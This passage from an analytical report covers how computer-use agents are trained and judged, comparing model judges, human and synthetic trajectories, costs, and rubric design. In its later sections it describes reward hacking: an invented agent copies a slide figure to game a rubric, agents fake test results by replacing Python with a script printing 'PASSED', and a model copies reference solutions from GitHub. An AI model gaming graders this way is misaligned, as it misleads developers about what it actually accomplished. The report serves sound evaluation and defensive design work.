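At these rates, about four out of five rejections would be mistakes in a dataset like the earlier example, where nearly every trajectory is good. Of its 946 good and 54 bad trajectories, the fine-tuned judge would reject about 199 good ones and 50 bad ones. It therefore makes sense to have people review the rejected trajectories instead of discarding them. The judge would also accept about four bad trajectories, which no person would see. The test didn't cover people's mistakes, so this calculation assumes that the judge does as well on them as on agents' mistakes.

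GPT-4o also gave all six agents in the main comparison higher success rates than human evaluators did, by 3 to 10 percentage points, although it ranked them in nearly the same order. The largest gap was for the agent that ran on GPT-4o. A single case can't establish that a model rates its own work too highly, but it is a reason to check a model's judgements of its own work.

### Near-identical tasks

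Phone tasks are short, and many agent failures are obvious. In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from human recordings with a median of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, then carried out both. Swapping the recordings matched each instruction with a trajectory that looked competent and complete but missed that requirement. In one case, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed someone carefully drawing, colouring and exporting one with a pentagon.

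Without the instruction, a judge could barely tell matched trajectories from swapped ones and called about 99% of both successful. A judge given the instruction but only the last screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than guessing.

Each score is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good trajectories accepted and the share of bad ones rejected. A judge that always gives the same answer gets 50%. The table shows results for a hard set of 528 items, except the last column, which shows the score on 683 easier ones. Some judges could use tools to open screenshots selectively, and others received the whole trajectory at once.

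| Judge | Good accepted | Bad rejected | Balanced accuracy | Easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole trajectory at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |

Judges with similar overall scores would produce very different datasets. If GPT-5.5 were the only filter on the 946 good and 54 bad trajectories, it would keep about 679 good and 5 bad. Qwen would keep 887 good and 21 bad. A developer with plenty of cheap recordings might prefer GPT-5.5, but one who had paid for hours of expert work would lose more than a quarter of the good trajectories by using it.

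The judges score lower on the hard set than they would in ordinary use, because Lù and colleagues chose items that three other models often got wrong. The bad trajectories are also all near misses, without the crashes and endless loops that are easy to spot. The judge models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

The judges were particularly weak at detecting unwanted side effects, where the annotator does the requested work but also does something harmful that nobody asked for. In one recording, the annotator updated a project as instructed and then posted to a channel read by all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 both rejected the trajectory and identified the problem as a side effect in only 24.1% of such cases, and no other judge with tools did better. Some of the remaining trajectories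 were rejected for the wrong reason, which would still keep them out of a dataset.

In the human part of the project, reviewers dropped 327 of the 850 recordings that were meant to be correct, or 38%, because they couldn't resolve their doubts about them. DigiData's filter removed about 5%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because longer tasks offer more opportunities for error and Lù and colleagues needed unusually clean examples for a benchmark. Still, they suggest that a low rejection rate can reflect a lenient check as easily as good data.

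This care was expensive. Turing, the vendor, reported the following hours for each of the 850 recordings.

| Stage | Hours per recording | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the task and recording it | 4.00 | 3,400 |
| First review | 1.70 | 1,445 |
| Review of the type of mistake | 0.25 | 212.5 |
| Second review | 1.20 | 1,020 |
| All stages | 7.15 | 6,077.5 |

The original estimate was 1,960 hours in total, and the work overran because of extra rounds of review. Checking took 44% of the time, or more than three hours per recording, though recordings average about 12 minutes. Having GPT-5.5 judge a trajectory cost about 40 cents.

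Despite all this review, nobody measured how often independent reviewers agreed, so the judges are scored against reference labels with an unknown error rate. When a judge and a label conflict, the judge may occasionally be right.

### Judging single steps

A single verdict on a whole trajectory doesn't show which steps were detours or mistakes that were later corrected. *OSWorld-Pro* tests whether models can label each step as its human annotators do. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the two labels, yes and no. A perfect match would score 100. The human column compares the annotators' labels with those of reviewers who hadn't seen them.

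| Question about the step | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Is it aimed at this subgoal? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model is nearly as good as a person at following what the agent is trying to do and noticing when it succeeds, but much worse at recognising that a subgoal is impossible. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of steps, and the model did so in only 5.1%. Longer reasoning lowered the model's feasibility score, from 67.5 with no reasoning to 61.9 with the most.

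People also agree less on feasibility and progress than on the other two questions, so part of the gap may come from ambiguity. If an agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug in the same step, a reviewer could defend either answer about whether it made progress. But the human reviewers faced the same ambiguity and still scored above 90.

The model is again cheaper than human annotators. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled all 305 tasks for about $250, whereas the human labels took more than 5,000 hours. NVIDIA then used it to rank agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, by the subgoals they completed, which it judges well. It placed four other models above itself, and NVIDIA took this as reassurance about bias. Only human scores for the same attempts could show whether it had scored its own too generously.

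For training data, the weak score on progress is more serious, because when a demonstration contains detours, developers want to exclude from the loss the steps that make no progress. A model can identify the trajectories that finished the job, but people are still considerably better at finding the wasted steps in them.

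## Are human trajectories better training data than machine-made ones?

A developer can have an existing agent attempt the tasks and keep its successful runs, instead of paying people to perform them. Two tests compared equal numbers of human and machine-made trajectories. Agents trained on the machine-made trajectories did better on web tasks and at least as well on desktop tasks, but in both tests the two kinds of data also differed in ways other than who performed the tasks.

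### The same web tasks, done by people and by an agent

Gupta and colleagues collected 2,700 web trajectories from people and 2,700 from an automated agent, using the same instructions for both, and trained a model on each set. The automated agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It read the accessibility tree instead of the screen, but software saved a screenshot at every step, so both training sets contained the same kind of input.

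| Training data | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop (shopping tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 human trajectories | 35.4% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| 2,700 synthetic trajectories | 53.0% | 16.8% | 24.4% |

These rates correspond to about 27 and 50 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a gap too large to be due to chance in the evaluation. Gupta and colleagues also trained models on much larger sets.

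| Training data | Trajectories | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 28,000 | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| Synthetic only | 106,000 | 67.8% | 22.0% |
| Both | 134,000 | 68.5% | 21.4% |

The synthetic set was almost four times as large as the human one, so comparing the two on their own is a weaker test of quality than the matched test. Adding the human trajectories to the synthetic ones gave a more useful result, which was almost no change in the scores. Both changes are probably noise, since the full mixture scored 21.9% on Online-Mind2Web in another of the paper's tests.

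The model trained on 28,000 human trajectories did worse on WebVoyager than the one trained on 2,700, possibly because of the tasks. Gupta and colleagues wrote many of their synthetic tasks for the websites in WebVoyager. If the matched test drew on those tasks, its human recordings were closer to the benchmark than the larger human collection was. The choice of tasks would then have mattered more than a tenfold difference in the number of recordings.

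### What else differed between the two sets

Gupta and colleagues suggest two reasons for the matched result. People take detours on unfamiliar websites, and these end up in the training data. The automated agent could also read the accessibility tree, which describes buttons and links whose purpose may be hard to recognise on the screen, and this probably made its routes more direct and consistent. Imitation theory suggests a drawback, since the trained model sees only screenshots and can't observe everything its teacher acted on, but in this test the cleaner routes seem to have mattered more.

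They list further possible causes of the full-scale result: there were fewer human trajectories, their tasks were less like those in the benchmarks, the scrolling was irregular, some actions occurred only in the human data, and a model added the thoughts to the recordings afterwards.

The added thoughts could also have affected the matched test. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on machine-made web data with and without thoughts written after the fact. Across two model sizes and three benchmarks, the thoughts lowered the success rate on a single attempt in five of six comparisons, by up to 6 percentage points, but raised the chance that at least one of four attempts would succeed. The Gemini agent presumably wrote its reasons before acting, so the thoughts added to the human data afterwards may explain part of that data's deficit.

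The set-up suggests another possible cause, which Gupta and colleagues don't raise. They used WebVoyager's model judge both to filter their synthetic trajectories and to score the WebVoyager benchmark. A model trained on the filtered runs may have learned what gets a run accepted, such as a confident final answer, as well as how to do the tasks. But this overlap can't explain the whole result, because the synthetic data had an even larger relative advantage on Online-Mind2Web, which a different judge scored.

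The other possible cause is the step limit. The full-scale ablations allowed each agent 30 steps per task. Human trajectories in the final dataset average 20.8 steps, and those of the single automated agent average 11.4. A model that copies the longer human trajectories is more likely to run out of steps, and the benchmark counts the task as failed even if the agent would have finished it with more steps.

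The matched test is therefore a fair guide for a developer choosing between these two ways of producing data, but it is weak evidence about whether people are worse teachers than agents. The human data combined people's clicks with explanations that a model added later and screenshots from a browser extension, while the agent that produced the other data had better access to the page.

### Removing bad steps from machine-made data

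Automated agents also make mistakes, and a judge that looks only at the result misses many of them. He et al. built the WebSTAR dataset by having OpenAI's computer-use model attempt 1,326 web tasks 16 times each. GPT-4o judged 13,338 of the roughly 21,000 attempts successful. o4-mini then graded each step, and fewer than half of the steps in the successful attempts passed.

The grader receives the recent screenshots with the actions marked, and an enlarged image of where the agent is about to act. It restates the action in words and decides whether it helps with the task. It then proposes three alternatives, predicts their results, and lowers the score if one of them is clearly better. For example, if the answer is already on the screen, reporting it is better than scrolling further. Scores run from 0 to 10. A step that scores 5 or less stays in the history but doesn't count towards the loss,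 much like the faulty steps in AgentNet.

Training on all 97,000 steps from the successful attempts gave an average success rate of 29.9% on ten WebVoyager websites, while training on only the 46,000 steps that passed gave 39.6%. Much of the benefit seems to come from removing the middling steps as well as the worst ones. When the developers kept the dataset the same size, a cut-off of 2 gave 29.7% on a single attempt, while cut-offs between 4 and 8 all gave 40% to 44%.

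The grader is far from accurate. On 100 steps that the developers labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 73% of the time (a kappa of about 0.46). The developers approved 52 of the steps, while the grader approved 47, including 11 that the developers had rejected. Filtering this sample would therefore cut the share of bad steps from 48% to 23%, but it would also discard nearly a third of the good ones. That was evidently a good trade for a developer who could easily generate more attempts, though it would be a worse one for expert recordings.

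Gupta and colleagues filtered only whole trajectories. If detours are the main weakness of human recordings, filtering individual steps should improve the human set more than the synthetic one. Repeating the matched test with both sets filtered this way would show whether the gap between them closes.

### A desktop comparison

In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AgentNet's human recordings with synthetic desktop data. Their method starts with strong agents performing 168 benchmark tasks. People check the runs and keep the shortest one that reaches the goal without obvious detours or harmful side effects.

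GPT-5.1 then picks three to five moments in each run when the screen makes new actions possible, such as when a settings window appears, and proposes new tasks that could start there. Software replays the run to that moment, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with the new task. One checked run can thus produce many trajectories that share a reliable beginning.

If Claude drifts from the new task, a model can rewrite the instruction to match what Claude did. For example, if Claude clicks on font size 19 instead of 20, the model can change the instruction to ask for 19. This saves a run that would otherwise count as a failure, but the dataset then contains a task Claude happened to do rather than one somebody wanted.

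A model judge checks each finished run, and two more filters remove steps that don't fit the task or the change on the screen. Annotators audited 100 accepted runs and considered 87 successful, so about one in eight accepted runs may have failed, though most of the disputed cases were borderline.

Each method in the comparison had a budget of 1,000 trajectories. The AgentNet recordings came from the same operating system and applications as the test. Wei and colleagues also produced simpler synthetic data by having GPT-5.1 invent a task from a screenshot and Claude attempt it from the beginning. The table gives success rates on the OSWorld tasks they had not used to generate data.

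| Training data | GLM-4.1V-9B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.9% | 16.8% |
| AgentNet, human | 5.1% | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| Simple synthetic | 5.1% | 5.6% | 17.8% |
| ANCHOR | 7.0% | 7.9% | 20.6% |

The percentages imply a test of 214 tasks, so ANCHOR's lead over the human data is between four and nine tasks. The simple synthetic data and the human data differ by at most three tasks, which is too few to rank them.

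The setup also favoured the synthetic data. Claude worked inside the benchmark's own virtual machines, while AgentNet's annotators used their own computers, and Wang and colleagues made sure that the annotators' tasks did not overlap with OSWorld. Given this disadvantage, the human recordings did well to match the simple synthetic data. The reasoning added to them also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

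A thousand trajectories may be too few to judge either source. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell to 13.1% after training on 300 of ANCHOR's trajectories and passed its original level only with more data. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model first had to adapt to an unfamiliar format. The same problem could explain why the human data did not improve this model.

ANCHOR's step filters contributed only one to three extra tasks, depending on the model. Its runs begin from routes that people have already checked, so the filters may have less to remove than in WebSTAR.

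### The case for human recordings

OpenCUA's agents kept improving as Wang and colleagues added recordings. A model trained on 7,000 trajectories from Ubuntu completed 9.8% of OSWorld tasks. With 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS, it completed 18.5%, even though OSWorld runs on Ubuntu. In separate tests, increasing the Ubuntu data from 3,000 to 10,000 trajectories raised the average score across three benchmarks by 72%, and increasing the Windows and macOS data from 3,000 to 14,000 raised it by 125%. In both cases, the score rose by an average of roughly 40% per doubling of the data. Gains from Gupta and colleagues' mixture levelled off much earlier. Training on all of it instead of a tenth raised the Online-Mind2Web score only from 20.4% to 21.9%.

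These gains show that more recordings help, but not that people had to make them. Wang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with the same number of synthetic trajectories added instead, and each new recording also added more of Claude's reasoning to the training data. For their largest model, they supplemented the human data with 8,000 runs by an agent built on OpenAI's o3.

Human labels have a clearer record in grounding, the narrower skill of finding the element on the screen that an instruction refers to. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* describes GroundCUA, a dataset of 56,000 screenshots from 87 desktop applications, with 3.56 million human-verified labels, about 64 per screenshot. Models trained on it achieved the best results on five benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training data used in earlier work.

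This is good evidence that dense, accurate labels help, but it doesn't directly compare human labels with machine-made ones, because the earlier datasets differed in other ways too. Gupta and colleagues automatically generated more than 7 million grounding examples from the web, where the accessibility tree gives the position of each element. Human labels are probably more useful for desktop programs that don't reliably expose this information.

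The best argument for human trajectories is that they can cover tasks that agents can't yet do. *UI-Mate* makes this argument from experience with automated runs, and Wei and colleagues make it about synthetic data that starts from invented tasks. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks 16 times each, as in WebSTAR, and succeeds 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other. On average, it will produce about 14 good trajectories for the easy task and fewer than two for the hard one. Any task it never completes will be missing from the data.

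The accepted trajectories for hard tasks will also be less reliable. If the agent succeeds in 2% of attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, then about 73% of the accepted trajectories are failures. These rates are assumptions, but the same problem arises whenever successes are rare and the judge accepts some failures.

The two comparisons provide little evidence about such tasks. The agent that produced Gupta and colleagues' synthetic data can complete 85.6% of WebVoyager when given 100 steps. The matched set may also have included only tasks that the agent had completed, since the rest of the dataset was filtered that way. If so, it excluded the tasks that the agent failed, which are the ones people are best placed to demonstrate. A fairer test of human data would use tasks that the best available agent usually fails.

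### Small human sets, extended by a model

Some projects collect very little human data and have a model extend it. For *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025), two people recorded 312 tasks on Windows in a single day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thought for each step, then proposed nine other actions for the same screen, each with its own reasoning. Nobody carried out these alternatives. The agent, PC Agent-E, trained on all ten actions for each step, about 27,000 examples in total.

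This raised the success rate of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 14.9% to 36.0% on an improved version of WindowsAgentArena with 141 tasks. Claude itself scored 32.6%, completing five fewer tasks. The paper's other tests help separate the people's contribution from Claude's.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human trajectories | 17.2% |
| 3,120 trajectories by Claude | 26.2% |
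| 312 human trajectories and 2,808 by Claude | 26.9% |
| 312 human trajectories, with Claude's alternatives at each step | 36.0% |

The human trajectories alone accounted for 2.3 of the 21.1 percentage points of improvement, and even those contained thoughts written by Claude. Adding them to Claude's complete runs let the agent complete one more task. Most of what the agent learned therefore came from Claude. This fits the developers' finding that the agent's planning improved, its thoughts grew longer and it corrected itself more often, while its knowledge of the software and the accuracy of its clicks did not clearly improve.

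Yet Claude's alternatives were far more useful when they started from screens that a person had reached. When Claude carries out a whole run itself, one mistake can spoil every later step. Along a person's route, each suggestion starts from a sensible position, whatever Claude suggested before. People therefore helped mainly by providing good starting points, more than by showing what to click.

It is less certain that these starting points had to come from people. The developers appear to have trained on all 3,120 of Claude's runs, including the failures, whereas they had filtered the human recordings and let annotators discard bad ones. A better control would test whether the human recordings keep their advantage over Claude's successful runs when alternatives are added to each step of those runs in the same way. The method also improved a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, only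 from 5.0% to 6.4%.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, used only 78 examples, each built from one request. Sixty of the requests came from the work of developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from changes to public software projects. Four doctoral students then worked with GPT-5 on each request until the task succeeded. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning and called the tools, and the students gave feedback and clarifications. The examples are long, averaging 42,400 tokens.

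Fine-tuning on this data raised the AgencyBench score of GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, from 45.1% to 73.5%. The same model reached only 47.8% after training on 10,000 examples from another dataset. Xiao and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity.

The evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and the agent used the same command-line tool in the test as in the training examples. One test task is to build the board game Gomoku in stages, from a basic board to an advanced computer opponent. The paper's example of a user request is a Gomoku project with the same stages. If that request was in the training set, the test partly measures memory. Without the command-line tool, the average score on seven other measures of coding and tool use rose only from 48.7% to about 50%.

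*LIMI* is also weak evidence for human demonstrations, because GPT-5 performed the actions. The students may have contributed a great deal by choosing realistic requests and correcting GPT-5's mistakes. To measure this, the developers would need a second set of trajectories in which GPT-5 worked alone on the same 78 requests.

### What the two kinds of data cost

For desktop trajectories of similar length, human recordings have cost about three times as much as synthetic ones.

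| Dataset | Cost per trajectory | Average steps | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet, human recordings with Claude's reasoning | about $1.41 | 18.6 | 7.6 cents |
| ANCHOR, successful runs only | $0.47 | 17.2 | 2.7 cents |

AgentNet was cheap for human-made data. If annotators earned the $30 an hour reported for Surge's platform and still recorded ten tasks an hour, each recording would cost $3, excluding the cost of adding the reasoning. Long, carefully checked tasks cost far more. Each recording for *AGENTHORIZON* took 7.15 hours, so it would cost $114 in wages even at $16 an hour, the lowest rate reported for Mercor's contractors.

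The price of synthetic data depends on how often the agent succeeds. If each attempt costs 25 cents, a success costs 50 cents when half of the attempts work, but $12.50 when only 2% do. At 25 cents per attempt, human recordings at AgentNet's price are cheaper once the agent's success rate falls below about 18%. This calculation leaves out the cost of judging the attempts, which also rises as successes become rarer.

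In this case, a small amount of human work made the synthetic data much faster to produce. Claude operated virtual machines for about 900 hours to produce 3,120 complete runs. Writing alternatives for the 312 human recordings took it three hours on the same hardware, because it only had to look at saved screens and could work on many at once. The two annotators had spent about 16 hours in total on the recordings, or roughly three minutes per recording.

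### Using a demonstration without training on it

A developer can also put a demonstration, or instructions written from it, into the agent's prompt and leave the model unchanged. This suits procedures specific to one company, such as which approval a refund needs and where staff record it. An agent that has never seen the procedure can't generate a correct example by trying, but a single recording may be enough to explain it. If the procedure changes, the company can replace the recording without retraining the model.

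The quality of each recording matters more in a prompt than in fine-tuning. One clumsy route is a tiny part of the fine-tuning data, but a recording in a prompt may be the only example the agent has. The agent in SCUBA that copied the annotator's longer route to the Reports page had the demonstration in its prompt.

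## What do experts supply when agents learn by reinforcement?

When an agent learns from its own attempts, the expert writes the task instead of performing it. The expert also prepares the files and tools, and defines success precisely enough for a program or a model judge to score thousands of attempts. A flaw in that definition affects every attempt.

For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. Typical products include a copy of Excel in which the agent must make a pivot table of revenue by region, and a copy of a Bloomberg terminal in which it works out companies' growth rates. An office environment can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one. Developers buy the tasks mainly for reinforcement learning, but also keep successful attempts as examples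 for supervised fine-tuning.

### A task with five criteria

In this invented example, a bank is considering a loan to a food company. The agent gets a prompt to work out the company's average annual revenue growth from 2021 to 2025, leaving out a division it sold in 2023. The agent must save the calculation as a spreadsheet and write a memo on whether the company meets the bank's lending policy. The starting folder holds the annual accounts, the policy and slides from the company's management.

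Revenue was £80 million in 2021, including £20 million from the sold division, and £88 million in 2025. The correct growth rate is therefore

(88 / 60)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 10.0%

The policy requires at least 5%. Suppose an agent removes the sold division but spreads the growth over five years instead of four, and so gets 8.0%. It also overlooks a footnote marking the 2025 accounts as unaudited.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
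|---|---|---|
| The memo gives the growth rate as 10.0%, to within 0.1 points | 4 | no |
| The spreadsheet takes the sold division out of 2021 revenue | 2 | yes |
| The memo concludes that the company meets the 5% minimum | 2 | yes |
| The spreadsheet contains formulas | 1 | yes |
| The memo warns that some figures are unaudited | 1 | no |

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, turn such a list into a score with the formula

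score = Σ_k w_k s_k / (sum of the positive weights)

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The attempt above scores 5/10, or 0.5. A criterion can also have a negative weight, for example to penalise invented figures.

The training method that they use, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares their scores:

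advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then favours attempts with a positive advantage over those with a negative one.

### A loophole in the rubric

Suppose management's slides include the phrase "underlying growth of 10% a year". An agent could copy this figure without opening the accounts, conclude that the company qualifies, put one pointless formula in the spreadsheet and add a standard warning about unaudited figures. It would fail only the criterion about the sold division and score 0.8.

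If the group also contains two attempts that scored 0.5 and one that scored 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The copied attempt has an advantage of +1.4, while the two that scored 0.5, which did most of the analysis, have an advantage of 0, so training would make the agent more likely to copy.

A reviewer could find the loophole by reading the highest-scoring trajectories and noticing that one never opened the accounts. The reviewer could also lower 2025 revenue to £85 million, which changes the right answer to 9.1% while the slides still give 10%. Once the rubric has the new answer, an attempt that copies the slides fails the main criterion. The expert can also require the formula to calculate growth from the revenue figures and the warning to name the 2025 accounts. The copied attempt then scores 0.2, for a conclusion that happens to be right.

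*APIFlow-Bench*, which tests agents on long chains of requests to software services, had a similar fault. An independent team tried to defeat the finished grader and found six faults, according to *APIFlow-Bench* (2026). One let the agent copy the required value from data it already had, so the developers replaced that value with a distinctive one that appears only if the agent makes the proper request. Another check rejected correct amounts of money because they lacked a currency label that the agent had no way to know.

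### How experts write and test criteria

Rubric writers at the vendor Surge AI read several model answers before writing a rubric, then restate in their own words what the user wants and why. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article on economics. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary.

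The author then grades one answer by hand and checks that the model judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart". The author had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants at the start of words counted.

Surge also avoids splitting criteria too finely. In the loan task, if giving a percentage, rounding it and labelling it each earned a separate point, a confident wrong answer would score almost as high as the right one.

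People can test a whole task by doing it. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, a coding agent drafts the tests, and two people independently complete each task. The developers then look for loopholes, partly with adversarial tests written by coding agents, and separately check whether the grader scores correct work too low.

### Hidden requirements and tests that reject valid work

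The best-documented faults are in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems reported in public software projects. The grader runs tests, hidden from the agent, that the project's developers wrote for their own solution.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks, three to a task. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, a user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

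OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It removed any task that even one reviewer flagged as having a serious problem, a rule it acknowledged was probably overzealous. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, the rule would remove 27% of the sound tasks.

Many faulty tasks still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name, `get_annotation`, that the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. Because the audit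 selected tasks that were hard for the model, the 59.4% figure overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 of the full 500, or 16%, are faulty.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter selected 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken.

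In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) went further, repairing 391 of the tasks and discarding 89. Their total is much higher than OpenAI's, partly because 228 of the repairs concerned the grading software or the environment. The most common fault in the tasks themselves was a requirement missing from the instructions, which affected 141 tasks. One hidden test expected an application to appear as "Sample", while the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No agent had passed this task, but all five systems shown in the paper's example solved it once the engineers added the missing rule.

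To check a repaired instruction, a second engineer wrote a solution from it without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The repair went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

### Criteria that an agent can meet without doing the work

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested graders on attempts already known to be right or wrong. For example, they removed one step from a correct solution, which should make it fail, or added a harmless step, after which it should still pass.

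On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, they examined 146 airline and banking tasks. In 33 of them, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing, yet it accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a wrong value. In another 24, the correct response leaves the database unchanged, so the database check gives the same result whether the agent responds correctly or does nothing. An agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of these 24 tasks.

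Some graders in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, failed in more elaborate ways. One grader for a data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to an attempt that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another searched a statistical script for five patterns of text without running it, and passed a version that replaced patients' survival times with random numbers.

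Agents can also exploit the software around the tests. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the same container the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed that a program could get full marks without editing any source code, by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". They now apply the agent's changes to a clean copy before running the tests. They also block internet access while the agent works, because one model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

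| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Faulty | How the auditors looked for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1,699 | 68.3% | three developers per task, with any serious flag counted |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 59.4% | at least six engineers per task |
| SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI's audit) | 731 | about 30% | automated filter, then AI agents and five engineers per task |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 39% | known right and wrong attempts |
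| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 34% | reference solutions with a section removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 33% | attempts written to expose faults in the grader |

An audit's method affects which faults it finds. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. It left out any task with tests so lenient that the model always passed. Zhang and colleagues deliberately constructed wrong attempts, and leniency was the main problem they found. Of the 158 suspected faults in Agents' Last Exam that survived a second check, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

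### What these audits imply for training tasks

All six are benchmarks, so these figures don't give the fault rate of the private tasks that developers buy for training. Private tasks are likely to have similar faults where their makers use the same methods, such as turning a public project's bug reports and tests into tasks. They may be better, because experts write many of them from scratch, or worse, because few outsiders inspect them.

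A test that rejects valid work lowers an agent's score in a benchmark, but the same fault has different effects in reinforcement learning. If a pass-or-fail test rejects every attempt, they all get the same score, so the agent learns nothing from them and the developer wastes computing power. If a few attempts pass because they happen to guess the hidden function name, training favours that guess over equally good solutions.

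A lenient grader is more dangerous than a strict one because it rewards incomplete work. Developers can discard tasks that the agent never passes, which removes many of the strictest tests. Lenient tests survive this filter because an agent can use a loophole to pass even an impossible task.

### Difficulty and personal taste

Tasks are useless for training if the agent always or never passes them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so a second annotator should try to solve it without help. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time. Experts have to keep writing harder tasks as the agent improves.

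The number of attempts matters too. In CoreCraft, Surge's simulated company, the agent makes 16 attempts at each task. If its pass rate is 2%, all 16 will fail about 72% of the time. Partial credit helps because it can give failed attempts different scores, but it also lets an agent collect easy points, as in the loan example.

A rubric can also reflect one expert's preferences. The author of the loan task might require the memo to open with its recommendation, while another analyst would present the calculation first. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) proposes treating a programming task as faulty if most of five competent developers, given the prompt but not the tests, would write solutions that the tests reject.

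For the loan task, a second analyst could write the memo without seeing the rubric. If the analyst's work is sound but fails a criterion, the author should either state that requirement in the prompt or drop it. But the author shouldn't remove every judgement of taste. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees noted that many programs pass the same tests although some are better designed, and a developer may be paying an expert to recognise the difference.

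### Prices and review

The prices below come from Barber and Denain, many of whose interviewees sell environments. The interviews date from about the start of 2026, and the market has probably changed since.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
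| Contract with a developer | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

If 200 tasks share a $20,000 website, it adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500. Training on a task can cost more than the task itself. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task, so a bad task bought for $200 could waste more than ten times its price in computing.

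Interviewees named resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality, and said it takes many rounds of testing to achieve. They found it easier to recruit experts than to manage them and check their work. One researcher wondered how to make sure contractors weren't "just using LLMs". Another complained about buggy copies of websites that people had made quickly with AI.

Thorough checking can cost as much as a cheap task. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $200 per task.

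### Can a model write the rubric instead?

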